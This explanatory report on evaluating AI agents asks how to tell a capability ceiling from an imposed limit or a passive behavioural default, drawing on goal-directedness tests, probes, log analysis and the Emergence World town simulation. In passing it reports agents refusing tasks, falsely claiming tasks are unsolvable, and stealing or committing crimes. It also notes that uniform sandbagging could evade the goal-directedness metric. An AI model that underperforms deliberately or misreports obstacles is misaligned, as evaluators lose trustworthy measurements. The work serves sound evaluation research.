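The strong agent builds the taller tower but achieves only half of the improvement over chance that it is capable of. More encouragement might improve its towers, while the weak agent needs to get better at measuring.

The score is not very informative for very weak agents. If the predicted result is only 15.2 cm, building a tower 0.1 cm taller raises the score by 0.5. The formula also assigns zero to random action rather than to inaction. If we counted no tower as 0 cm, the strong agent would score −6.25 for doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by excluding runs that weren't complete after a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Their scores therefore better describe agents that finish the task carelessly than agents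 that never finish it.

### What the models did

The researchers used four tasks, which they built from five subtasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Subtasks used for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights | Measuring |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer | Listing divisions, calculating heights, choosing the best division |
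| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, plus building |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

To make building harder, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time and added a distracting Wikipedia passage 20% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

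Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference could be due to chance. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts these two models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and argues that the test is nearly saturated. If so, the test can't show whether newer models are more goal-directed than the best ones from early 2025.

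Much of the shortfall came from the models measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings. It didn't take them, and built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from plain performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on the larger task, so they scored lower.

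The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. A separate test, closer to ordinary inactivity, had the agent stack 15 blocks. The tower collapsed partway through, and the agent could either stop or start again. In one run GPT-4 cited the wind and stopped after reaching five blocks, while in another Gemini 1.5 Pro started again and stacked all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness tended to build higher towers in this test.

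Everitt and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could change the score. In one prompt they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", and in another they told it that its answer didn't matter, so there was no reason to bother. On Information Gathering, the first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the results stayed far below the prediction. The experiment covered only one task and one model, which was already among the most goal-directed, so it provides little evidence of how much a prompt could help a model with a low score.

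### Lack of effort or trouble combining skills

The method assumes that an agent able to do every part of a task can also do the whole task. But combining the parts may require an ability that none of the subtasks tests, so an agent could use its full capability and still score below 1.

There is good evidence that language models have trouble combining steps they can do separately. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on questions that combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. On average, the models got both steps right 80% of the time when asked about them separately, but answered the combined question correctly 51% of the time. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for the others, while people without special expertise did about equally well on the combined questions and the separate steps. If we treat the chance of guessing correctly as zero, the goal-directedness formula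 would give these models about 0.64, even though nothing suggests that they were holding back.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, found the same pattern in agents, which often fail the whole task even when they make most of their individual tool calls correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) checked whether agents had the relevant facts right at each decision. For every strong system it tested, most errors came from choosing a wrong action despite knowing the facts. Depending on the system and situation, the agent had failed to combine the facts, followed an irrelevant cue or chosen the wrong next step. All of these failures would look like a lack of effort if we only compared the agent's success on the parts with its success on the whole task.

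Everitt and colleagues recognise the problem and reply that, according to the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the whole task. For example, the models almost always understood that they had to measure the blocks before deciding how to stack them. On three of the four tasks, though, the models needed a hint that their first guess at a division might not be the best.

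The researchers also led the Gemini models through the task one subtask at a time, without clearing the conversation. The models generally did better than when they received the whole task at once. The conversation was at least as long, so its length can't be the main reason for the shortfall, except perhaps for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in some long conversations.

This doesn't answer the objection about combining skills, because leading a model through the subtasks also combines the skills for it. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) reports a similar improvement when agents that operate phones receive a task already split into parts. It attributes this to the difficulty of managing several subtasks, not to greater effort, but either explanation fits both experiments.

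The reply is most convincing for Information Gathering. Once an agent has good estimates, it only has to pick the two tallest blocks, and all the models could improve their estimates by measuring more, as they did when measuring was their only task. An agent may still lack the ability to judge how accurate its measurements need to be for the larger task, but that seems a less likely explanation for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote that it should take more measurements. The reply is much weaker for GPT-4o on Plan and Execute, where planning and building at the same time could be harder than doing either alone.

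A better test would include the combining step among the subtasks. An evaluator could give the agent noisy height estimates, ask it which blocks to stack and whether it needs more readings, and use its answers in the prediction. *STaD* (2026), which breaks reasoning problems into steps and gives models different amounts of help, found that some models lack individual skills while others have the skills but can't combine them. The same approach could help show how much of an agent's shortfall is due to low effort.

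The method can also overestimate goal-directedness, because an agent may hold back on the subtasks too. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. But they also treat the number of readings an agent takes in the single-block task as a separate sign of goal-directedness, and find that this number mostly increases with the main score. If the number of readings does reflect goal-directedness, the low-scoring models were already making less effort on the subtask, so their predicted results were too low and their scores too high. An agent that deliberately underperformed by the same proportion on every task could get a perfect score. *GDM paper* suggests using the method to look for sandbagging, but it would catch only an agent that underperforms more on the whole task than on its parts.

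### Probing what the agent represents

An agent may also fail because it acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour alone can't identify such cases, because consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The study therefore examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

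The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid by the shortest route, moving one square at a time around walls. It saw the whole grid as text before each move. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, and on 15 by 15 grids, 78.7% were.

When Arghal and colleagues added a key that had no use, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An evaluator who saw only the longer routes might mistake this distraction for a lack of effort.

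To find out what the agent represented, the researchers trained a probe (a small classifier) to predict from these activations what each square contained. If a probe predicts well on new grids, the activations must contain information about the squares' contents, whether or not the model uses it. This probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it was worse at finding walls.

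Arghal and colleagues used these predictions to draw the map that the agent seemed to have, then worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on that map. They conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the share. The agent has only four possible moves, and more than one can be optimal, so some mistakes will match an inaccurate map by chance. The agent also probably had some information about the grid that the probe missed, because averaged across grid sizes, 86.9% of all moves were optimal on the real grid and only 82.5% on the decoded map.

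A second probe was designed to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. After the agent had reasoned but before it moved, the best version predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the agent reasoned, accuracy on the first move was only 41.5%, but the probe was better at predicting sequences of five or more moves than it was after the reasoning. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The agent therefore seems to represent a rough plan in advance and to focus on the next move as it reasons.

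Such a probe could help explain inactivity, even when the agent wrote nothing about its plan. If an agent represented the right plan but didn't follow it, that would rule out one kind of capability ceiling, the inability to come up with the plan. It wouldn't prove a behavioural default, because the agent might still be unable to carry the plan out.

However, Arghal and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify any unused capability. They trained the plan probe to predict the moves the agent made, not the best ones, so the probe can't reveal a good plan that the agent ignored. The closest cases are the 42.1% of suboptimal moves that were also suboptimal on the decoded map. In these, the agent may have had good enough information and failed to act on it, or the probe may have misread the agent's map.

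It is also unclear whether the information the probes read affects what the agent does. To test this, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, at least at some positions in the text. The model seems to spread the relevant information across its layers, so reading a plan from one layer doesn't show that this layer controls the agent's actions.

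### Agents without a goal and agents under a limit

Everitt and colleagues' formula requires a result $R$ that the agent has been told to aim for, and Kozachek and Srivastava's office agents had no such goal under the open prompts. An evaluator could count how many of the office's problems each agent resolved, but a low count wouldn't show that the agent had failed to use its abilities towards its goal, because nobody had asked it to resolve them. The evaluator could give the agent that goal and then measure its goal-directedness. A high score would show that the agent uses its abilities well when told what to do, but it might still do nothing when left to choose.

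An agent with an explicit goal may also have other aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block many times. A low score might then reflect training that works as intended.

The comparison also assumes that no limit affects the full task more than the subtasks. Suppose an agent takes five readings when it measures a single block. Measuring five blocks this way and then stacking two of them takes 27 turns. Under a cap of 12 turns, the agent can take only two readings per block, so it will seem to be making less than half the effort. An evaluator can correct for this by applying the same cap in the simulation, so the prediction is based on two readings per block instead of five.

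Arghal and colleagues also limited their agent, running it at its lowest reasoning setting because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning about large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. The low setting may have caused some of its mistakes on those grids.

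## How to test which explanation holds

A low score fits all three explanations, so an evaluator must change the agent's conditions and see whether its output changes. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Reading the log and counting limits need no new runs, while lifting limits or changing the prompt requires repeating the evaluation. Writing subtasks or training the model also takes considerable human work.

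The table gives each explanation's predictions, assuming that it is the only cause.

| Test | Capability ceiling | Imposed limit | Behavioural default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | Failed attempts, repeated errors | Cut-off replies, rejected calls, long waits | Normal finishes, few attempts, needless questions |
| Count runs that hit a limit | Few, or many that were stuck | Many that were still making progress | Few, or many that were only rereading |
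| Lift the limits | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| Urge the agent to act | More attempts, few more successes | Little change | Large rise |
| Supply a plan without urging | Rise if planning was the obstacle | Little change | Little change |
| Test the subtasks | Fails at least one, or fails to combine them | Passes those that fit within the limits | Passes |
| Fine-tune briefly | Slow gains or none | Little change | Large rise after a few examples |

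No single test separates all three explanations. If lifting the rate limits changes nothing, for example, the cause may be a capability ceiling or a passive default. Many agents also have more than one problem, in which case these predictions can fail.

### Reading the log

An evaluator should first check how often the harness called the model and why each reply ended. Providers label each reply with the reason it ended. In Anthropic's system, "end_turn" means the model finished normally, "max_tokens" means the reply reached the length cap set by the developer, and "model_context_window_exceeded" means the conversation filled the context window. A reply can reach its length cap halfway through a tool call. The harness can't run an incomplete call, so unless it retries with a higher cap, the agent seems to have written some text and done nothing.

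Another of Anthropic's labels, "pause_turn", can show that a run hit a limit the evaluator never set. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and by default it pauses the model after ten rounds of using these tools in one request. The model can continue only after the harness sends the reply back, so a harness that treats the pause as a finish ends the run early.

OpenAI gives a reason for each incomplete reply, such as a length cap or a content filter. It marks refusals in the content of the reply instead, so a program that looks only for incomplete replies could miss them. Google Cloud labels invalid tool calls, which would help with cases like Gemma's unreadable turns in the empty folder. Rejected requests have no such label, so the evaluator has to count them separately.

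How a run ended suggests what to test next but doesn't establish the cause. *Reveree* (2026) examines agents that reverse-engineer software, working out what a compiled program does. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ran out of budget, 25% gave up and 19% reached a cap on planning rounds. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, which suggests a strong default, but a prompt telling it not to give up turned only 10% to 15% of those failures into successes. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per task turned 14% of the failures of Anthropic's Opus into successes. *Reveree* attributes most failures to comprehension, because the agents recovered a program's overall structure but couldn't understand the details. Anyone repeating these tests should also rerun some failures with nothing changed, since a few will succeed by luck.

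Counts of messages or tool calls can also mislead, because an agent can produce many of both while refusing a task. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs by nine models on computer security tasks. One model was among the most active by message count but made no attempt at nearly a third of its tasks. About 30% of its runs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those runs were refusals. It entered most of these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs.

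Other models in the study began the work and later stopped calling tools. They declared the task impossible, asked for help or told the user what to do, while the harness kept prompting them to continue. A low share of replies containing a tool call is a simple sign of such runs. The share should be close to 100% in this harness, but was below 75% for three models. The newest models, released by May 2025, hardly ever gave up this way, so the problem may be less common now.

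*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on reading transcripts. It advises ruling out faults in the environment, such as missing tools, before judging the agent. It suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, and choosing runs that came close to a limit or produced tool errors. When the question is why an agent does little, the shortest runs matter too. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their own analysis, which made sense for studying refusals, but doing the same here would delete much of the evidence.

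Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, because models phrase them differently. Dubois and colleagues therefore had a language model sort runs into four groups: earnest attempts, refusals followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusals. Its labels agreed with a researcher's on 99% of 400 samples. While checking the labels, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable or the environment was broken, and they added these cases to the avoidance group.

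When diagnosing inactivity, it's better to keep agents that call a task unsolvable in a separate group. Such an agent may lack the skill, may be right that a tool is missing, or may be giving up too easily, and the evaluator is trying to find out which.

An agent's own account of why it stopped is weak evidence for any of these explanations. One model in UK AISI's study wrote at length that it couldn't continue because it had no access to the program files. A claim like this is easy to check by looking in the folder or seeing whether another agent solved the task in the same environment. Lin and colleagues found that models tend to recognise failure late, so an agent that is cut off may leave an optimistic account of a task it had no chance of finishing.

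It can also be unclear whether an agent stopped too early. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the output meets the required end conditions. This definition is easy to apply if the task is to make every test pass. "Do what you want" sets no end condition, so by this definition an agent given that prompt cannot stop prematurely.

### Counting and lifting limits

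The evaluator should list every limit, including those on parts of a run. A harness may cap the whole run at 15 minutes, each command at three minutes, and the length of each reply, and it may give helper agents a separate budget. In Inspect, token caps can be nested, and the tokens an agent uses count towards all of them. Raising the cap on the whole run therefore does not help an agent limited by a tighter inner cap.

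Next, the evaluator counts the runs that reached each limit and reads their last few turns. More time would probably have helped an agent that was fixing one bug after another when time ran out, but probably not one that was reading the same file for the tenth time.

It's easiest to lift all the limits at once. If output rises, restoring them one at a time shows which one mattered. If it doesn't, the log should be checked to confirm that the change took effect. UK AISI, for example, set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models it tested, but one developer's models hardly used reasoning. A higher score can also mislead if a longer run mainly gives the agent more chances to guess.

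Replacing the model with a stronger one doesn't test ability alone, because the new model may also have different defaults or be slower. In Kozachek and Srivastava's offices, 60 runs took less than an hour with the fastest models and eight hours with the slowest, or less than one minute per run compared with eight. A five-minute cap would hardly affect the fast models but would end the average run of the slowest. A stronger but slower model could therefore do less work under such a cap, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that ability wasn't the problem. UK AISI's working-time cap wouldn't solve this, because a model that writes more slowly also uses more working time on each reply.

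### Urging the agent and supplying a plan

An explicit task gives an agent information about what to do and pushes it to act, so the large effect of the summary task in the offices could come from either. The prompt to "see what needs doing" had little effect, but it contained little information and only a weak push.

To separate the two, an evaluator can run four prompts with the same records and limits.

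| Prompt | Says what to do | Urges the agent to act |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Do what you want." | No | No |
| Urging: "Choose something useful to do here and finish it before you stop." | No | Yes |
| Neutral prompt, plus a note in the folder listing the steps for an overdue review | Yes | No |
| Urging, plus the same note | Yes | Yes |

If urging alone produces most of the improvement, the agent could already choose a task and do it, so a default was limiting how much it did. If the note alone produces most of the improvement, the agent probably couldn't find a task or work out the steps. If the agent needs both, it has both problems. If neither helps, it may be unable to carry out the steps, or its default may be too strong for a prompt to change.

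The note is the harder test to interpret because developers train models to follow instructions, so an agent may treat a list of steps as an order. One way to check this is to replace the note with a plan for a job that nobody needs, such as renaming old meeting minutes. If the agent does that job too, almost any plan will get it working, and the useful plan may have helped only because the agent took it as an order. The agent may also never open the note, which the log will show.

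Urging has its own problems. "Finish it before you stop" may tell an agent for the first time that it is allowed to change the files. It may also produce filler or unwanted changes, so the evaluator should count correct results and mistakes instead of files.

Production rates can also change when the prompt doesn't. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one open prompt in one office, again with 15 runs per model, Llama's production rate rose from 53% to 100%. If they had added an encouraging sentence before the repeat, it would have seemed to cause the increase. When they reworded the open prompts, Llama's rate varied from 30% to 100% across wordings and offices. It is therefore safer to run the neutral and urging prompts during the same period, in mixed order, and to use several wordings of each.

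### Subtasks and brief fine-tuning

If neither higher limits nor urging helps, the evaluator can test the agent on each part of the task separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with measuring and stacking blocks. Repeated failure on one part is good evidence of a ceiling, provided the agent tried and had the tools it needed. Passing every part is weaker evidence against a ceiling, because the agent may be unable to combine them.

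Subtasks are short and come with explicit instructions, so an agent that passes all of them may still have struggled with the whole task because of a limit or a default. Repeatedly doubling the length of a subtask until it resembles the full task can help separate the possible causes. If the success rate drops at the length where runs start reaching a cap, the cap is the likely cause. If it drops well before that, the agent may be making more mistakes as the task gets longer, or stopping before it has to.

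Brief fine-tuning is the last test because it requires good demonstrations and access to train the model. A large improvement after a few examples, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments, suggests that the model already had the ability. A failure to improve proves little if the demonstrations were poor. The evaluator should measure improvement on tasks that weren't among the examples, since the model may have memorised those answers.

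Even a real improvement may not show that the agent was passive, because the examples could, for instance, have taught it the right format for its commands. As a control, the evaluator could train a second copy of the model on the same number of examples from an unrelated job that uses the same tools. If this copy also starts working on the original task, the training can't have taught it much about that task. The training could still have taught it the command format, so the evaluator should compare the number of invalid commands before and after. If the unrelated examples don't help, the result is unclear, since training on other tasks also did little for Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models.

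### Varying the limit and the instruction together

Testing the limit and the instruction separately can hide the effect of both. In this invented example, an evaluator runs an agent 100 times in each of four conditions and gets these completion rates.

| | Neutral prompt | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Low cap | 10% | 30% |
| High cap | 12% | 70% |

An evaluator who raises the cap under the neutral prompt sees a gain of only 2 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval around a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $n$ runs each, is

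$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

which here is about ±9 points. The gain could easily be chance, so the cap seems not to matter. With the explicit instruction, however, raising the cap adds 40 points (±13). The likely reason is that under the neutral prompt the agent usually stopped before it reached the cap, while the instruction kept it working until it did. The number of runs that ended at the cap in each condition would confirm this.

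The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

$$(70 - 30) - (12 - 10) = 38 \text{ points}$$

Its interval must include the uncertainty in all four rates, so it is about ±15 points. Even the low end, 23 points, is a large effect.

Testing only the instruction would also have been misleading, because it adds 20 points under the low cap but 58 under the high one. How much of the total 60-point gain comes from the cap depends on which change is made first. Raising the cap adds 2 points if it comes before the instruction and 40 if it comes after. Reporting all four rates is clearer than splitting the gain between the two changes.

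Raising the cap can have the same proportional effect under both prompts and still produce an interaction in percentage points. If output is a product of factors, as in the formula $R = N \times a \times s$, each change may multiply the completion rate instead of adding to it. Raising the cap multiplied the rate by 1.2 under the neutral prompt and by 2.3 under the instruction. But the neutral conditions had only 10 and 12 successes, so the true neutral-prompt multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.6, and the proportional effect may have been the same under both prompts. Either way, a test under the neutral prompt alone would have missed how much the cap matters once the agent is working.

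Four conditions at 100 runs each need 400 runs. These would cost about $20 at the roughly $0.05 per run that Kozachek and Srivastava paid, or $4,000 at $10 per run, AISI's average under its 50-million-token cap. Detecting a small interaction would cost much more, because narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 950 runs per condition. If the 100 runs in each condition are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, these intervals apply to those ten tasks and are usually too narrow for claims about other tasks.

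### The failures that remain

With a high cap and an explicit instruction, the agent in the example still fails 30 times out of 100. Limits and defaults may still cause some of these failures, so its capability ceiling may be higher than 70%.

Suppose the logs show that 8 of the 30 runs were still making progress at the higher cap, 5 stopped early or asked a needless question, and 17 finished with a wrong result after a real attempt. The evaluator can raise the cap again for the 8 and try a different instruction for the 5. The other 17 are the most likely to reflect a capability ceiling, so the evaluator can next try giving the agent a plan, splitting the tasks into subtasks, or fine-tuning the model briefly. If none of these helps, the ceiling on these tasks is probably a success rate between 70% and 83%, depending on how many of the other 13 runs can succeed.

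How the failures are spread across tasks also matters. With ten attempts at each of ten tasks, 30 failures could mean that the agent failed three tasks every time, or that it failed every task three times. An agent with a 70% chance of success on a task would fail it ten times in a row only about 6 times in a million. Three tasks that always fail therefore suggest that the agent lacks a skill or a tool, or that the tasks are broken. To rule out a broken task, a person can try to solve it in the same environment with the same tools. Failures spread evenly across tasks suggest that the agent has the skills but is unreliable, in which case allowing it several attempts may help a lot.

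### When the evidence does not decide

Sometimes more than one explanation still fits the results. The gain of 2 points (±9) from raising the cap, for example, is compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of 11 points, which would more than double the completion rate. The change is not significant, but that doesn't show that the cap doesn't matter. Evaluators should decide before the runs how small an effect would still matter to them, and report the result as undecided if the interval includes both zero and an effect of that size.

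More runs can't distinguish between the remaining explanations if they predict the same result. For example, repeating the test with a higher cap can't separate a capability ceiling from a behavioural default when both predict little change. An evaluator also shouldn't choose between explanations if the result depends on the wording of the prompt or changes between repeated runs.

In other cases, researchers can no longer run the test that would settle the question. Kozachek and Srivastava's provider stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4 before they added their fifth prompt, and the replacement model's results can't show why the older model did so little. Published results may also leave out the prompts, the caps or why runs ended, and without these details an outsider can't do even the easiest tests.

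When tests don't settle which explanation holds, a report is most useful if it names the remaining explanations and a test that would separate them. For example, an evaluator might write that raising the rate limits made no difference under either prompt, that the agent may lack the skill or may be passive by default, and that the next step would be to test it on subtasks.

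## An unsettled case: the GPT-5-mini agents of Emergence World

In spring 2026, Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, put ten agents into a simulated town. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. All ten did little and died within seven days. The published results are detailed, but they don't show whether the agents weren't capable of doing more, lacked the opportunity, or tended not to act.

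### A town where energy costs credits

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Four copies each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All five copies had the same roles, rules, tools and starting conditions.

Each agent had a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for actions like walking, talking, writing blog posts, voting and setting fire to buildings. About 30 were always available. The rest appeared only when they seemed relevant to the agent's recent reasoning, or when conditions such as its location allowed.

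An agent loses energy constantly and dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to be at home and spend credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more by going to a landmark called Victory Arch and pitching for a grant, with evidence of something it has made or done. The other agents vote on who deserves the grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

Survival therefore depends partly on the other agents. Gifts and thefts only move credits between agents, so if nobody wins a grant, the whole town has only its original 30 credits to spend. Agents in other worlds begged for one credit at a time to avoid shutting down, which suggests that one credit is enough for a recharge.

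### How active the agents were

*Emergence World*, a May 2026 blog post by Emergence AI, reports that the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and "failed to take actions related to survival". Akkil and colleagues write that the agents "act but do not coordinate". Proposals reached the town hall, but nobody voted on them, and the agents declared only one of 90 possible relationships.

The table compares the five worlds. A tool or building counts as used if at least three agents used or visited it.

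| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Tools used | Buildings used | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 72.6% | 88.2% | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 76.9% | 94.1% | 281 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 56.4% | 64.7% | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 21.4% | 23.5% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 82.1% | 100% | 360 |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents died before they could explore more widely. Early death can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5-mini, because the Grok agents died within four days and still used far more of the town than the GPT-5-mini agents did.

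Still, at least three of the GPT-5-mini agents used each of 25 tools, so the harness could evidently parse many of their commands.

Akkil and colleagues don't give the number of actions in this world, but they report that 0.4% of them were violations. If the violations were the two crimes, the agents took about 500 actions, or 7 per agent per day over seven days. But the 0.4% may include the 23 violations flagged by a language model that checked every action. In that case, the agents took about 5,750 actions, or 82 per agent per day. For comparison, Kade, an agent in the Claude world, averaged about 122 per day.

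The higher estimate fits the other figures better. The five worlds produced 70,489 actions. If we estimate the totals for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds from flagged actions, about 20,000 actions are left for the Claude world, or 2,000 per agent, which is close to Kade's 1,826. If we use crimes instead, about 36,000 are left, and Kade would have been only half as active as the average Claude agent. This is far from conclusive, but the GPT-5-mini agents may have been fairly busy.

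The logs would settle this question. Akkil and colleagues write that they release them, but a June 2026 copy of Emergence AI's *Emergence World* page on GitHub still listed the tool-call data for all five worlds as "coming soon".

### Could the agents have survived?

GPT-5-mini may have been unable to work out how to stay alive. The prompt warned each agent in capital letters that it would die at zero energy, but that line didn't explain how to recharge. The line about self-care, a separate need, named a tool and told the agent to go home to use it. An agent could easily have followed that instruction while its energy ran out. When a need became critical, the prompt added an emergency notice that may have cleared up the confusion, but Akkil and colleagues don't reproduce its wording.

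Earning credits is harder. The agent has to produce evidence, go to Victory Arch, make a valid pitch, go home and recharge. It also needs votes. If it gets each of its five steps right 80% of the time, it completes the sequence on only 33% of attempts ($0.8^5$), even if the others always vote for it. It can try again, but its energy keeps falling.

Repeated attempts to recharge away from home would be good evidence of a lack of ability. So would pitches without evidence, or self-care when energy was the problem. If an agent had recharged several times and then let its energy run out with credits left, that would count against this explanation, because the agent would have known how to recharge and been able to pay for it.

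The credits each agent held when it died are therefore especially informative. An agent with none left had probably recharged earlier and then failed to earn more, although it may have given its credits away. Theft can't explain many empty accounts, because there were only two crimes. Agents may also have made good pitches that nobody voted for, in which case every agent could have had the skills to survive and still died.

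A later experiment offers weak support for the ability explanation. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports on Emergence World 2, which replaced GPT-5-mini with the newer and larger GPT-5.5. Only the Grok world failed to reach the halfway point of the 16 days, so the GPT-5.5 world lasted longer than the GPT-5-mini one had. But GPT-5.5 may also have a stronger tendency to act. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the company also changed the experiment, adding shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. And the Grok world died out on the fourth day despite using a newer model.

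### Limits that affect some models more than others

All five worlds had the same rules about where agents could use their tools, so those rules alone can't explain why the Claude agents lived and the GPT-5-mini agents died. But the same rules can affect one model more than another.

For example, the town runs in real time, so an agent with a slow model may get fewer chances to act before its energy runs out. Errors from the model's provider could have the same effect. The harness retries a failed call three times, and ten agents using one provider are more likely to hit its rate limit than two are. Akkil and colleagues don't report how often the harness called each agent or how many calls failed.

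The reasoning settings may also have differed. The Grok model's identifier shows that it ran without reasoning. Akkil and colleagues say they ran GPT-5-mini with the default context window and temperature (which controls how random the output is), but they don't say how much reasoning it did. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning greatly affected how many steps a model could carry out.

Part of the prompt could also have limited what agents did. It told them to use "only one function per turn", but also to end each turn by calling a function that records their mood. An agent that followed both instructions literally couldn't do anything else. Most models probably understood that they could make several calls in sequence, but one that didn't would have achieved much less per turn. Because the harness allows more calls, this would be a behavioural default caused by a confusing prompt,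 not an imposed limit.

It's unclear whether location prevented the agents from voting. Akkil and colleagues write that agents can vote only at the town hall, but their list of tools shows no such restriction. The logs could distinguish at least three cases. If the agents never opened the list of proposals, they may not have known there was anything to vote on. If they tried to vote from elsewhere and the harness blocked them, location stopped those votes. If they read a proposal at the town hall and left without voting, neither ignorance of the proposals nor location explains it, and a behavioural default becomes more likely.

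Long gaps between calls, or a series of failed calls before each death, would support an imposed limit as the main cause. This explanation would be less likely if the GPT-5-mini agents had about as many opportunities per day as the Claude agents and usually ended their turns themselves.

### Could they have been passive by default?

The prompt gave the agents goals, which makes it less likely that they talked and waited for lack of one. Each role had its own aim. The innovation leader, for instance, was supposed to achieve the highest rate of proposals, collaborations and experiments in the city. Every agent also had the "ultimate goal" to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Emergence AI says that the environment as a whole had no goal, but these agents had much more direction than those in experiments where agents chose their own task.

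The prompt even had a section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", which warned agents that empty talk and passive observation would reduce their energy and influence. The town's constitution made voting a duty. So if the agents were able to act and didn't, their default was strong enough to persist despite repeated instructions.

A less extreme version of this explanation is that an agent may have kept busy with its role while neglecting its energy. The prompt encouraged agents to explore, do science, keep a diary, post on the billboard and hug each other, so staying alive was only one of many demands. It is hard to say whether such neglect is a default or a lack of ability, because deciding which instructions matter most is itself a skill. Telling the agent in the prompt to put survival first would help to separate the two.

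If an agent had already recharged successfully and still had credits, but spent its last hours chatting, updating its to-do list or ending its turns immediately, that would be strong evidence of a behavioural default. An agent that spent those hours trying to recharge, pitching for a grant or asking others for credits wasn't passive about survival, even if it neglected other things.

### The same model in the mixed world

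Two agents in the mixed world also ran on GPT-5-mini: Horizon, the explorer, and Spark, the innovation leader. Horizon's four violations made up 2.0% of its actions, so it took about 200 actions. The two agents together took about 1,000, so Spark took around 800. The two Claude agents in the same world took more than 4,000 each.

These totals don't show that Horizon and Spark were less active while they were alive, because Akkil and colleagues don't report when either died. If Horizon died on the second day, 200 actions would be a lot. At least one of the two probably died, because only three agents survived and two of those seem to have been the Claude agents. The Claude agents wrote a welcome letter to a planned new resident when three agents were left.

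Their individual logs would still be useful. If Spark voted on proposals or won a grant in the mixed world, the model could do so, and the missing votes in its own world would need another explanation. If both agents failed to recharge even when they had credits and other agents explained how, a lack of ability or a strong default would be a more likely cause than a problem with the town's economy.

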